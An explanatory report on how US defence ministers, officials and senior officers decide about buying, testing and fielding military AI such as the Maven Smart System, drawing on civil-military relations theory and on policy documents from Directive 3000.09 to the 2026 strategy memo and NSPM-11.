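# How defence officials and senior officers make decisions about AI, and what those decisions mean for society

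## Who decides about AI in a defence ministry

A defence ministry is the government department that raises, equips and directs a country's armed forces. Defence ministries now buy artificial intelligence (AI) for routine work, such as scheduling repairs and tracking spare parts, and for work that can lead to people being killed, such as reading intelligence reports or picking out possible targets in drone video. A small number of people decide whether to buy each system, how well it must work before soldiers rely on it, who may use it and for what. They are ministers and their appointees, the officials who run research and purchasing, and senior officers, meaning generals and admirals and the colonels and navy captains who can be promoted to those ranks.

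In a democracy, elected leaders and their appointees have the final say over the armed forces, a principle political scientists call civilian control. Most of what follows is about the United States, because it has the fullest public record of how civilian control works for AI. The US defence ministry is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

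### The basic terms

A decision-support system is software that recommends, ranks or summarises for a person who then decides. One example is a program that marks ten probable missile launchers on a map and leaves the choice to an officer. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. One example is a drone that flies to an area, finds a launcher and dives onto it without further input from anyone.

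In practice, the line between software that suggests and a person who decides is less clear, since an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds is still formally deciding. A former senior defence official who spoke to DefenseScoop for *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) distinguished a platform that generates targets for humans to review from one that the military does its targeting from. The official thought that one product could shift from the first role to the second. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

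A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Private companies build these models mainly for civilian customers, and a ministry that wants one has to agree terms with the company that makes it. Test and evaluation means checking whether a system works as intended, both before and after the military fields it (gives it to units for real use).

Risk tolerance is which harms a decision-maker will accept, and at what likelihood, in return for a benefit such as fielding a system sooner. A general who wants a tool quickly because his troops are dying without it may accept a high chance of one harm but only a low chance of another.

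### The American chain of command

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, orders for military operations go from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander of a combatant command, unless the President directs otherwise. A combatant command is a headquarters that controls forces from several services for one region or one function. There are 11 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, and a four-star general or admiral leads each.

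The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the Army, the Navy and the other services organise, train and equip forces, then provide them to the combatant commands, which conduct the operations. Below the Secretary, therefore, the official who buys an AI tool and the officer who uses it in a war often answer to different superiors. Both ultimately answer to the Secretary, which is a large part of why one person's view of AI can have so much influence.

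The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise but do not command, although outsiders often take them for the top of the military hierarchy. The U.S. Code (2023) lists eight members: the Chairman and Vice Chairman, the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the chief of the National Guard Bureau. The Chairman outranks every other officer, but the Code bars him from exercising military command over any of the armed forces. The President may send messages to the combatant commanders through him, and the Secretary of Defense may ask him to oversee their activities, but neither arrangement gives him authority over the commanders.

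The Chairman influences decisions about AI by giving advice. By law, he identifies new capabilities that advances in technology make possible, and recommends investments, experiments, and trade-offs among cost, schedule and performance. He can tell the Secretary and the President that he thinks a tool needs another year of testing, but he cannot order a combatant commander to stop using it.

### From purchase to use

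A decision-support tool that reads drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports and proposes targets would closely resemble the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

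The legislature approves spending and writes the law. In Washington a mature system becomes a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which gives Congress something definite to fund, cut or attach conditions to. Congress can also delay a program. *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports an official's complaint in 2022 that Congress had held up a planned handover of Project Maven. But legislators may get involved only after a system is in use. By March 2026, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Maven Smart System's move to program-of-record status, commands were already using it in real conflicts and the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown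 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Maven was starting to raise issues that Congress would want to oversee more closely.

The head of government sets the general direction, as President Trump did in June 2026 with a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The President can also reorganise the department, but how far he can do so without Congress is not settled. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robotic systems through the forces. The President can create such a command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the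 special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need a new statute. However, Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. Precedent supports the National Law Review's reading, since Trump established US Space Command by memorandum in December 2018. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 tells officials to confer with Congress about the extra powers by the end of December, and adds that if no legislation comes the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

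The defence minister sets deadlines for carrying out policy and decides which office holds which power. Feinberg's Maven memo, described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), is an example. It contains almost two dozen instructions, due by the end of September 2026. It transfers management of the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a program office under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and puts all the contracts under an existing Army agreement. A minister can also rewrite the approval process. Hegseth set out to do this for weapons that shoot down drones, which had historically taken a long time to approve, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

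Research and buying offices choose the supplier and write the contract. In ExecutiveGov's report *Cameron Stanley*, the chief digital and AI officer of that name claims that choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months. Before software can run on military networks, an "authorising official" must also accept the security risk in writing. Stanley said that these approvals can take up to 18 months and that the Pentagon is reviewing the process to speed it up. Feinberg's memo makes the undersecretary for research and engineering the authorising official for Maven. The undersecretary also helps steer the transition and may adjust its timetable if a task would harm delivery to the forces, so the same office helps roll out the tool and accepts the risk of running it.

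Testers find out whether the tool works. For the imagined system, they would measure how often it mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, and how much worse it performs in fog or against decoys. Each service has its own testers, and the Pentagon also has an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the Secretary and to Congress. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for Maven. It may, but he wrote this after the system had been used in war. Software also changes after the first test, and AI increasingly writes the changes. Rules that took effect in September 2026 require a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

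Pentagon policy calls for lawyers to review a weapon before the forces acquire it. A tool that only proposes targets is arguably not a weapon, so it is less clear how this review applies to it. During operations, military lawyers also advise commanders on which attacks the law of war permits, but the commanders decide.

The field commander chooses whether and how to use what the ministry has bought. Title 10 lets a combatant commander use his forces as he considers necessary and assign command functions to subordinates. Orders from above and the commander's own delegations, rather than Title 10's provisions on combatant commands, determine what rank must approve a target. The public seldom sees these orders or delegations.

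The last decision-maker is the operator at the screen. In a public demonstration in March 2026, Stanley showed the sequence in Maven. A few mouse clicks turn an object on the display into a "detection", which moves into a workflow. The system then helps staff compare courses of action and find the best aircraft or weapon for the target. Someone selects an option, and the order goes out from the same program. DefenseScoop reports that this has cut the sensor-to-shooter time from hours to minutes or less.

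The number of possible operators is growing too. A licence that took effect in October 2026 lets Marines at any level obtain accounts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Army is adding the system to its courses (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*). Defence officials described using Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war, an average of about one every three minutes. Staffs work on many targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but it gives an idea of how quickly the person at the end of this sequence has to judge.

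### Four choices that set risk tolerance

Officials rarely state their risk tolerance as a number. Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, provided that humans have confidence it will deliver violence only where they intend, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). How much confidence, and on whose measurements, he left open. The answer has to come from choices that people make at different points along the path from purchase to use:

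- Which uses to allow. A ministry might permit the tool for finding warships at sea and forbid it in cities. Presidents and ministers set these limits in policy, and suppliers sometimes try to set them by contract.
- How much testing to require, and whether a poor result stops the tool or only goes into a file.
- What rank may approve its use, both for fielding the system and for each strike. A higher rank usually means fewer and slower approvals.
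- How much harm to civilians to accept. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but gives no figure. Commanders can add one, for instance by sending any strike likely to kill more than a set number of civilians to a higher headquarters.

These choices interact. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tool proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 of the errors, ten bad strikes go ahead. If they have half as much time, they might catch only 25, and the same software leads to 25 bad strikes. A minister who insists on strict testing but then presses commanders for speed may cause more civilian deaths than one who buys a worse tool and allows more time for review.

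Armed forces mostly use the word "risk" to mean danger to their own plans. Title 10 requires the Chairman to write an annual assessment of the risks to US interests and to carrying out the national military strategy. He must define the levels of risk and state what he counts as "significant". If he finds a significant risk, the Secretary must send Congress a plan for reducing it. The statute's list of required contents has no item for foreign civilians, and the assessment is classified except for a summary.

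### How the choices reach society

People outside the armed forces feel the effects by five main routes:

- Harm to civilians in war: a wrong target that passes every check can kill people who had no part in any of these decisions.
- Surveillance at home: software that finds patterns in intelligence data can search data about citizens as well, so their privacy depends on which uses officials consider lawful.
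- Terms imposed on companies: a ministry can make its conditions the price of doing business, as when Hegseth told the AI company Anthropic, which wanted assurances against fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, to allow any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful.
- Secrecy: officials can decline to explain how they use a system, as the Pentagon did when it cited operational security in reply to DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, and this leaves voters and many legislators to judge policy without the facts.
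- Public money: taxpayers fund the systems, and a large contract can tie the forces to one supplier for years.

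## What theory predicts about civilians, officers and risk

Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how ministers and officers should divide decisions about war. Other scholars have studied why armed forces adopt new weapons and why they keep having accidents with them. The main books predate today's AI, so any predictions about AI are inferred from older cases such as aircraft carriers, nuclear alerts and counterinsurgency.

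### Delay against failure

Suppose an official must decide whether to field a target-recognition tool now or test it first. Each month of waiting allows harm d that the tool would have prevented, such as the deaths of soldiers hit by launchers nobody found in time. Testing takes T months and cuts the chance of a serious failure from p0 to p1. A serious failure causes harm L.

Fielding now has an expected cost of p0 × L. Testing first costs dT for the delay, plus p1 × L for the failures that testing misses. Fielding now is therefore the cheaper choice if

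dT > (p0 − p1)L

As an invented example, let d = 2, T = 6, p0 = 0.10 and p1 = 0.02. The delay then causes a loss of 12.

| Loss if the tool fails | Loss the official counts | Cost of delay | Expected loss that testing avoids | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 8 | Field now |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 80 | Test first |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 8 | Field now |

In the last row the official counts only a tenth of the loss, because outsiders bear it. He gets every fact right but still chooses to field now, which has an expected cost of 100 when everyone's losses are counted, compared with 32 for testing first. Testing first would look better to him only if he counted more than 15 per cent of the loss.

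Delay can also hurt foreign civilians. If the tool would replace a less accurate way of choosing targets, some civilians will die because testing delays it, and d should include those deaths. An official who ignores foreign civilians may therefore understate both sides of the inequality.

A test shorter than six months is also possible. Suppose a two-month test would cut the chance of failure to 0.05 (also an invented figure). When a failure costs 100, the short test has a total expected cost of 9, against 10 for fielding now and 14 for the full six-month test. The model also assumes that p0 is known before testing, although tests are run largely to find it out. It treats one loss of 1,000 as equal to ten losses of 100, although many people would accept a higher expected cost to avoid the single large loss.

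The harder question is who supplies these numbers and whose losses go into L.

### Huntington: leave officers to their profession

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington proposed a division of labour that he called objective control. Civilians decide when to use force and for what ends, then leave officers to plan and run operations. In return, officers stay out of politics. Huntington expected this arrangement to make armed forces both obedient and effective, since officers isolated from politics would become experts in the "management of violence" (Brooks 2020, *Paradoxes of Professionalism*). American officers still learn this view of their role. Brooks quotes Maj. Gen. William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote in 2015 that soldiers had grown up on Huntington's logic since they were junior lieutenants.

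Under objective control, ministers would decide what the forces may use an AI tool for, and officers would decide how reliable it must be and who approves each strike. Huntington's theory predicts that systems will be better run when ministers respect this division than when they press commanders to meet deadlines.

Technical, tactical and political decisions are hard to separate. Suppose software can be set to mark an object as a missile launcher at either 70 or 90 per cent confidence. An engineer could call the choice technical and a commander could call it tactical, but it also determines how many wrong targets reach a reviewer, which is a political matter if the targets are in a city.

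Brooks criticises Huntington for assuming that the military and political spheres are easy to tell apart, and for telling officers to keep all political considerations out of their analysis. Her main example is the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan, in which Gen. Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for more troops and seem to have underplayed the political obstacles to a successful counterinsurgency. Ten years later, McChrystal said that, as a "technician", he had needed the troops to reach his operational objectives. Huntington's standard would likewise allow an officer to give a minister poor advice about an AI tool, by reporting its hit rate but not how a strike on a wedding party would affect an alliance.

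Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025) goes further and connects Huntington's influence to American failures in long counterinsurgencies. This is more a suggestion than a finding, because those failures had many other causes. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* quotes a more damaging point from Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. He argues that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians never adopted objective control during the Cold War, yet the United States still prevailed.

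Huntington doubted that the American system suited his ideal. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956, reprinted 2012), he argued that the Constitution now obstructs civilian control, although its framers meant to secure it. One of his reasons was that officers answer to both the President and Congress, so those who lose an argument with one can take it to the other. An officer who thinks an AI tool is unsafe, or that the Secretary is too slow to buy one, has the same option.

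### Feaver: civilians watch, and may be wrong

Feaver's *Armed servants* (2003) treats civilians as a principal, who wants something done, and officers as an agent, who does it and may have other preferences. In this model, officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver calls doing what the civilians want "working" and anything else "shirking", so an officer who energetically pursues his own idea of the mission is also shirking. In the simplest version, an officer gains g by doing things his own way, civilians catch him with probability q, and the penalty is s. He shirks if g is greater than q × s.

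Suppose a ministry orders reviewers to examine every target that the software proposes, but a commander in a hurry lets his staff approve them in batches. If nobody checks, q is close to zero and the theory predicts batch approval. Civilians could check, but that takes time and expertise, and the more it takes, the less closely they are likely to look.

AI makes some monitoring much easier and some harder. Software can log who approved what and when, but a log does not show whether the reviewer thought about the target during the eight seconds it was on the screen. Finding that out would take an expert considerable time. On Feaver's logic, ministers would probably watch closely what is easy to count (accounts opened, deadlines met, minutes per strike) and rarely examine the quality of judgment. Officers would then improve the numbers that ministers see.

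Officers may also respond by bargaining. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, proposed that as civilians become better able to monitor officers and officers lose their autonomy, tacit bargaining over how many resources the president commits to a crisis becomes more common. By extension, a commander who has to send Washington a live feed of his targeting decisions might ask for more reviewers or aircraft in exchange.

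Feaver's other main idea is that civilians have a "right to be wrong". He holds that officers should advise candidly and then carry out a lawful decision even if they think it foolish. KUNC's commentary *Foreign Policy Presidents Wrong Is His Right* (2011) applied this idea strictly to President Obama's decision that year about troops in Afghanistan. Its writer thought that the decision was extraordinarily risky and that Obama had given no sound strategic reason for it, but that he had the right to make it.

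On this view, a Secretary who fields a tool with a one-in-ten chance of serious failure, against the advice of every tester, has done nothing improper if the order is lawful, but officers who then stall the programme have acted improperly. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) still calls this the principal norm for democracies, but says thirty years of American experience show how much it strains military professionalism. He now thinks he was right enough in theory "but perhaps not in practice".

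The norm that civilians have the right to be wrong also has a gap where AI is concerned. Civilians get the last word because voters can remove them, but foreigners living under the drones do not vote, and voters at home cannot punish a mistake that stays classified. The norm lets civilians choose how much of L to count, but does not ensure that they will count much of it.

In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) tests his position against President Bush's 2007 decision to send more troops to Iraq. "Professional supremacists" would have had Bush follow his commanders, and "civilian supremacists" would have had him overrule them. Feaver concludes that the case vindicates neither camp. Key commanders recommended against the extra troops, so deferring to them would have meant not sending them. Simply overruling the commanders might have set off a revolt of the generals and weakened support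 for the policy at home. Feaver judges that Bush's mixture of the two approaches worked better. Feaver had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, so he is well informed but has a stake in the conclusion, and nobody can test how the alternatives would have turned out. If his reading holds for AI, a minister who cuts testing by decree should expect leaks and slow compliance unless he first wins over some of the officers.

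### What officers and civilians want from force

How much this matters depends on whether officers and civilians want different things. In *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, Gelpi and Feaver (2002) compared the share of veterans in the executive branch and the legislature with American disputes with other states from 1816 to 1992. They used veterans because other research had found that veterans' opinions are closer to officers' than to those of civilians who never served. When the share of veterans was higher, the United States was less likely to start a militarised dispute but used more force once one had begun.

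Feaver and Gelpi's later book, *Choosing Your Battles*, deals with opinions directly. According to a 2006 review, they find that civilian elites are more willing than military elites to take on missions such as protecting human rights, while officers prefer more traditional ones. They also find that civilians are more willing to use force gradually, while officers want to use enough force to be decisive. In a review for the Independent Institute, Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, called the book important but not completely persuasive.

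These results suggest that officers are slow to enter a war but impatient with limits once in it. For AI, that means officers would have more doubts than civilians about campaigns that drones make look low-risk, but would ask for looser rules on targeting software once the shooting starts. In the model, an officer's estimate of d jumps when his own troops are dying. The link to AI is a guess, because the data on disputes end in 1992, the shares of veterans moved together with much else over 176 years, and approving a war is different from trusting a machine. Surveys of officers about AI are better evidence on whether they trust it.

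### Who pushes for new weapons

Both Huntington and Feaver take the weapon as given. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), and Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), asked where new ways of fighting come from, and Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* contrasts their answers. Posen found that armed forces left to themselves refine what they already do, and that change comes mostly from civilian leaders who step in because they fear a rival state. Before the Second World War, for example, British ministers pushed for fighter defences while air force leaders preferred bombers.

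Rosen found the source of military innovation inside the services, where officers compete over how to fight the next war. The officers who win are those who can get their followers promoted. Abu Muqawama (2007), a counterinsurgency blogger, quotes Rosen in *Promoting Counterinsurgents*: "Control over the promotion of officers is the source of power in the military." Adm. William Moffett, who ran American naval aviation in the 1920s, helped make flying a career that led to high command. Changing career paths in this way takes a long time. USNI Blog's *Thoughts from Stephen Rosen's "New Ways of War"* (2014) concludes from an earlier Rosen essay that a disruptive idea is only a first step, and that the services change over generations even when technology changes much faster.

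The Secretary's January 2026 strategy memo orders the Pentagon to become "AI-first". Posen would expect a civilian who is worried about rivals to push the services from above in this way. Rosen's theory predicts that such an order can quickly change what the forces buy, but that headquarters will plan much as before until officers who built their careers on AI become generals. A lieutenant commissioned this year is unlikely to become a general before the late 2040s.

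In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz compared how states adopt military innovations and concluded that adoption depends on money and organisational change. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, so few navies have made full use of them. AI appears to need less money, since a ministry can buy access to a commercial model for a small fraction of what it costs to develop one, but retraining staffs and taking authority away from established branches is still hard. Horowitz's theory therefore predicts that many states will buy military AI and far fewer will reorganise around it. It also predicts that younger, more experimental forces will be ahead of some richer, older ones.

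A force that buys AI without reorganising is poorly placed to manage risk, because it does not yet have people who know when to distrust the technology.

### Why organisations repeat their failures

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) explains why officials should doubt the values of p0 and p1 they receive. Sagan compared two schools of thought. One held that organisations can run dangerous technology safely if leaders put safety first, add backups and learn from mistakes. The other, founded by the sociologist Charles Perrow, held that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan tested both on the American nuclear forces, where the first school's predictions should have held up well, and found more support for Perrow's.

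In one of his cases, from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a safety device created a danger that nobody had foreseen. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots there heard the order to launch nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled to them to stop.

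Sagan also found that the organisations learned little from such episodes. People who knew of a mistake had careers and budgets to protect, superiors blamed operators instead of the design, and secrecy kept outsiders from comparing cases. People in a military AI programme have the same incentives. Sagan's theory predicts that internal reports will show fewer failures than occur, that inquiries will blame the operator, and that similar errors will recur. It also casts doubt on the usual remedy of adding a human reviewer. The reviewer may relax because the software has already checked the target, and the engineers may relax because a human will check it next.

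Hidden failures can reverse the decision in the model. Suppose the files put p0 at 0.10 but the true figure is 0.30 (both invented). With a loss of 100, testing would avoid an expected loss of 28, not the 8 implied by the files, and the delay cost is 12 in both cases. An official who trusts the files would therefore field the tool without testing it, although testing it first would be the better choice.

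### Telling the theories apart

Huntington and Feaver disagree about whether officers stay within civilian limits when civilians aren't monitoring them. If Huntington is right that professional ethos keeps them within those limits, a command that civilians seldom inspect should follow the rules on AI about as well as one they inspect often. If Feaver is right, review times should shorten and exceptions increase soon after inspections stop. Approval logs from before and after inspections stopped would be strong evidence for one view or the other, provided that the pace of fighting stayed similar.

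Sagan's work challenges Huntington in another way, because the closed, disciplined profession that Huntington admired is also good at keeping its errors secret. Researchers can check for this by comparing a ministry's own count of AI failures with a count by auditors, journalists or foreign investigators for the same strikes, since a low internal count alone could mean either that the system is safe or that the ministry is hiding failures.

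The timing of any change should help distinguish Posen's theory from Rosen's. Posen's would gain support if headquarters planned and fought differently within two or three years of the 2026 memo. Rosen's would gain support if purchases rose at once but practice changed only as the promotion lists did. If ambitious colonels avoid postings to the new Autonomous Warfare Command, Rosen would expect it to have little effect. But a Secretary can also influence promotions, and in 2007 Abu Muqawama hoped the Army would do so by having Gen. David Petraeus help choose new generals. If Hegseth orders new tools and also promotes the officers who favour them, a fast change in practice would fit both theories.

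## What the written rules say about acceptable risk

The main American policy documents on military AI establish who must justify fielding or delaying a system, but they give no figure for an acceptable failure rate. From 2012 to 2024, the Pentagon and the White House mostly required the people who wanted to field a system to show that it was safe enough. Since January 2026, they have moved much of the burden of proof onto officials who want more time, who must explain why.

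Nearly all of these rules are executive policy. A president can cancel a predecessor's memorandum by signing a new one, and a Secretary can rewrite the department's directives. Only Congress can change the few requirements set by statute.

### Directive 3000.09 and its three signatures

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who picks the area, the time and the kind of target, and then launches a weapon that finds its own targets, may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, because the directive does not require a human to approve every shot.

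The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, and three senior officials must normally approve it at each of two stages.

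| Stage | Who must approve | Some of what they must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Undersecretary for policy, undersecretary for research and engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets. If the weapon cannot stay within the intended time and area, it stops or asks an operator. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
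| Before fielding | Undersecretary for policy, undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Operators have adequate training, monitoring is in place and the legal review is complete. |

Any of the three officials can veto a weapon, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, even though the Joint Chiefs can only advise on most matters. The sponsor must seek new approvals if a later version's algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from what the officials approved.

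Many systems need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against incoming attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Software that only proposes targets, like the Maven Smart System, seems to fall outside the directive because it is not itself a weapon, even though Maven's output contributed to thousands of strikes in Iran. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", although the directive's general rules on testing and legal review would still apply.

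The directive comes closest to defining acceptable risk in its glossary, where minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Pentagon adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable, since the lowest possible risk would require never firing the weapon. But the directive does not specify what level is acceptable, and it assigns the undersecretary for research and engineering to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

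The definition of an unintended engagement matters just as much, because it includes civilian harm only at levels beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander accepts five civilian deaths for a target and the weapon kills five civilians, the weapon has not failed under this definition. In the earlier model, the definition excludes much of the loss L from the safety calculation before testing starts, and the commander's judgment determines how much.

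Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, was running the Pentagon office that handles the directive when the 2023 version came out. He called it "not a major policy change" and said that it prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Outside experts told the same publication that the new flowchart and working group would help programmes get through the process without imposing major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed that little had changed and called the directive an inadequate response to serious ethical, legal and security risks. They all read the text in much the same way, but they disagree about whether a demanding procedure is enough when the rules prohibit no outcome.

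### Principles, tenets and a list of prohibitions

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which Directive 3000.09 now applies to weapons. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand how the system was developed and how it works. "Governable" means that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. "Reliable" requires explicit, well-defined uses and testing within those uses. This requirement fits a missile seeker much better than a frontier model, which ministries buy partly because it can do jobs that nobody listed in advance.

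Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks followed in 2021 with a memo on responsible AI. Its six tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, the wider AI community (including allies) and the workforce. The memo asks programmes to build in oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of military AI at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), she stressed that the tenets have little force because "it's a memo, right, at the end of the day," not a department instruction.

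In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework, which listed uses of AI that no national-security agency could adopt. Agencies could not track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

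A second list covered "high-impact" uses, such as using biometrics alone to identify a person in real time for military action, or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Agencies could go ahead with these if they first assessed the risks, tested the system in realistic conditions, trained its operators and kept a human overseeing it. Chief AI officers could waive some of these steps.

The framework covered software that informs a decision, which Directive 3000.09 does not, as well as weapons that carry one out. Its prohibitions applied regardless of how well a system performed, so a better model did not make it acceptable to track a lawful protester.

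### The January 2026 strategy memo

The strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January shifted the burden of proof. In it, Hegseth told officials to assume that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers or users intend. Hegseth did not define the word or limit the statement to any type of system.

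Few people would disagree with him about a tool that drafts travel orders. But applying his sentence to a tool that picks targets means choosing between delay and failure before anyone has estimated the risk of either. The better choice depends on how bad a failure would be, as in the earlier example, so no ranking of the two risks can be right for every system.

Hegseth also ordered the chief digital and AI officer to arrange with suppliers for the forces to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". That timetable is demanding but plausible for office software. It would be hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09 for an autonomous weapon, because either three senior officials would have to review each substantially different version within a month, or someone would have to decide that the new version was not substantially different.

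The undersecretary for research and engineering set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. It can also escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. The memo's examples of "blockers" include test and evaluation, certification, and the authorisations that let software run on military networks. The board cannot waive the law of war or Congress's rule that major weapons must pass realistic operational tests before full production. But Directive 3000.09, the ethical principles and the 2021 tenets are not in statute. The memo does not name the directive among the things the board may waive, and the directive has its own waiver procedure through the Deputy Secretary, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether the board can waive it.

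The undersecretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. He also oversees the thresholds for acceptable risk, has been the authorising official for Maven since March, and runs the board that removes obstacles to fielding. One person can do all of this honestly, but the combination is awkward because separate offices usually ensure that someone with no stake in the schedule has to agree.

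The memo treats data similarly. An office that refuses a data request from the chief digital and AI officer must justify the refusal to the undersecretary within seven days, and he then fixes the problem or takes it to the Deputy Secretary. Users still need a security clearance and a valid purpose. But an official who thinks a database of intercepted messages should stay closed to an AI project must now make her case to the undersecretary, who is responsible for speeding up AI.

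To measure success, Hegseth asked for figures on deployment speed, cycle time, adoption, usage and mission impact, and said that usage and impact would be the main basis for future funding. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a budget review. None of the measures named in the memo is an error rate or a count of civilians harmed, though "mission impact" could in principle include wrongly chosen targets. This fits Feaver's theory, which predicts that civilian leaders will monitor what is easy to count.

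Hegseth introduced the policy in a speech at SpaceX that month. According to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing "are now treated as operational risks", and he redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that people use securely and lawfully. He expressly dropped "equitable" AI. He did not mention traceability or the ability to switch a system off, although both remain in Directive 3000.09. The strategy memo requires the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with it, so programme managers have to guess how much of the older principles still applies.

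### NSPM-11 and the overdue revision

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and set out four pillars. As the White House describes them:

- Adoption: agencies remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
- Adaptation: agencies use commercial or open-source AI from varied suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it.
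- Assurance: agencies test AI rigorously and make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable it.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

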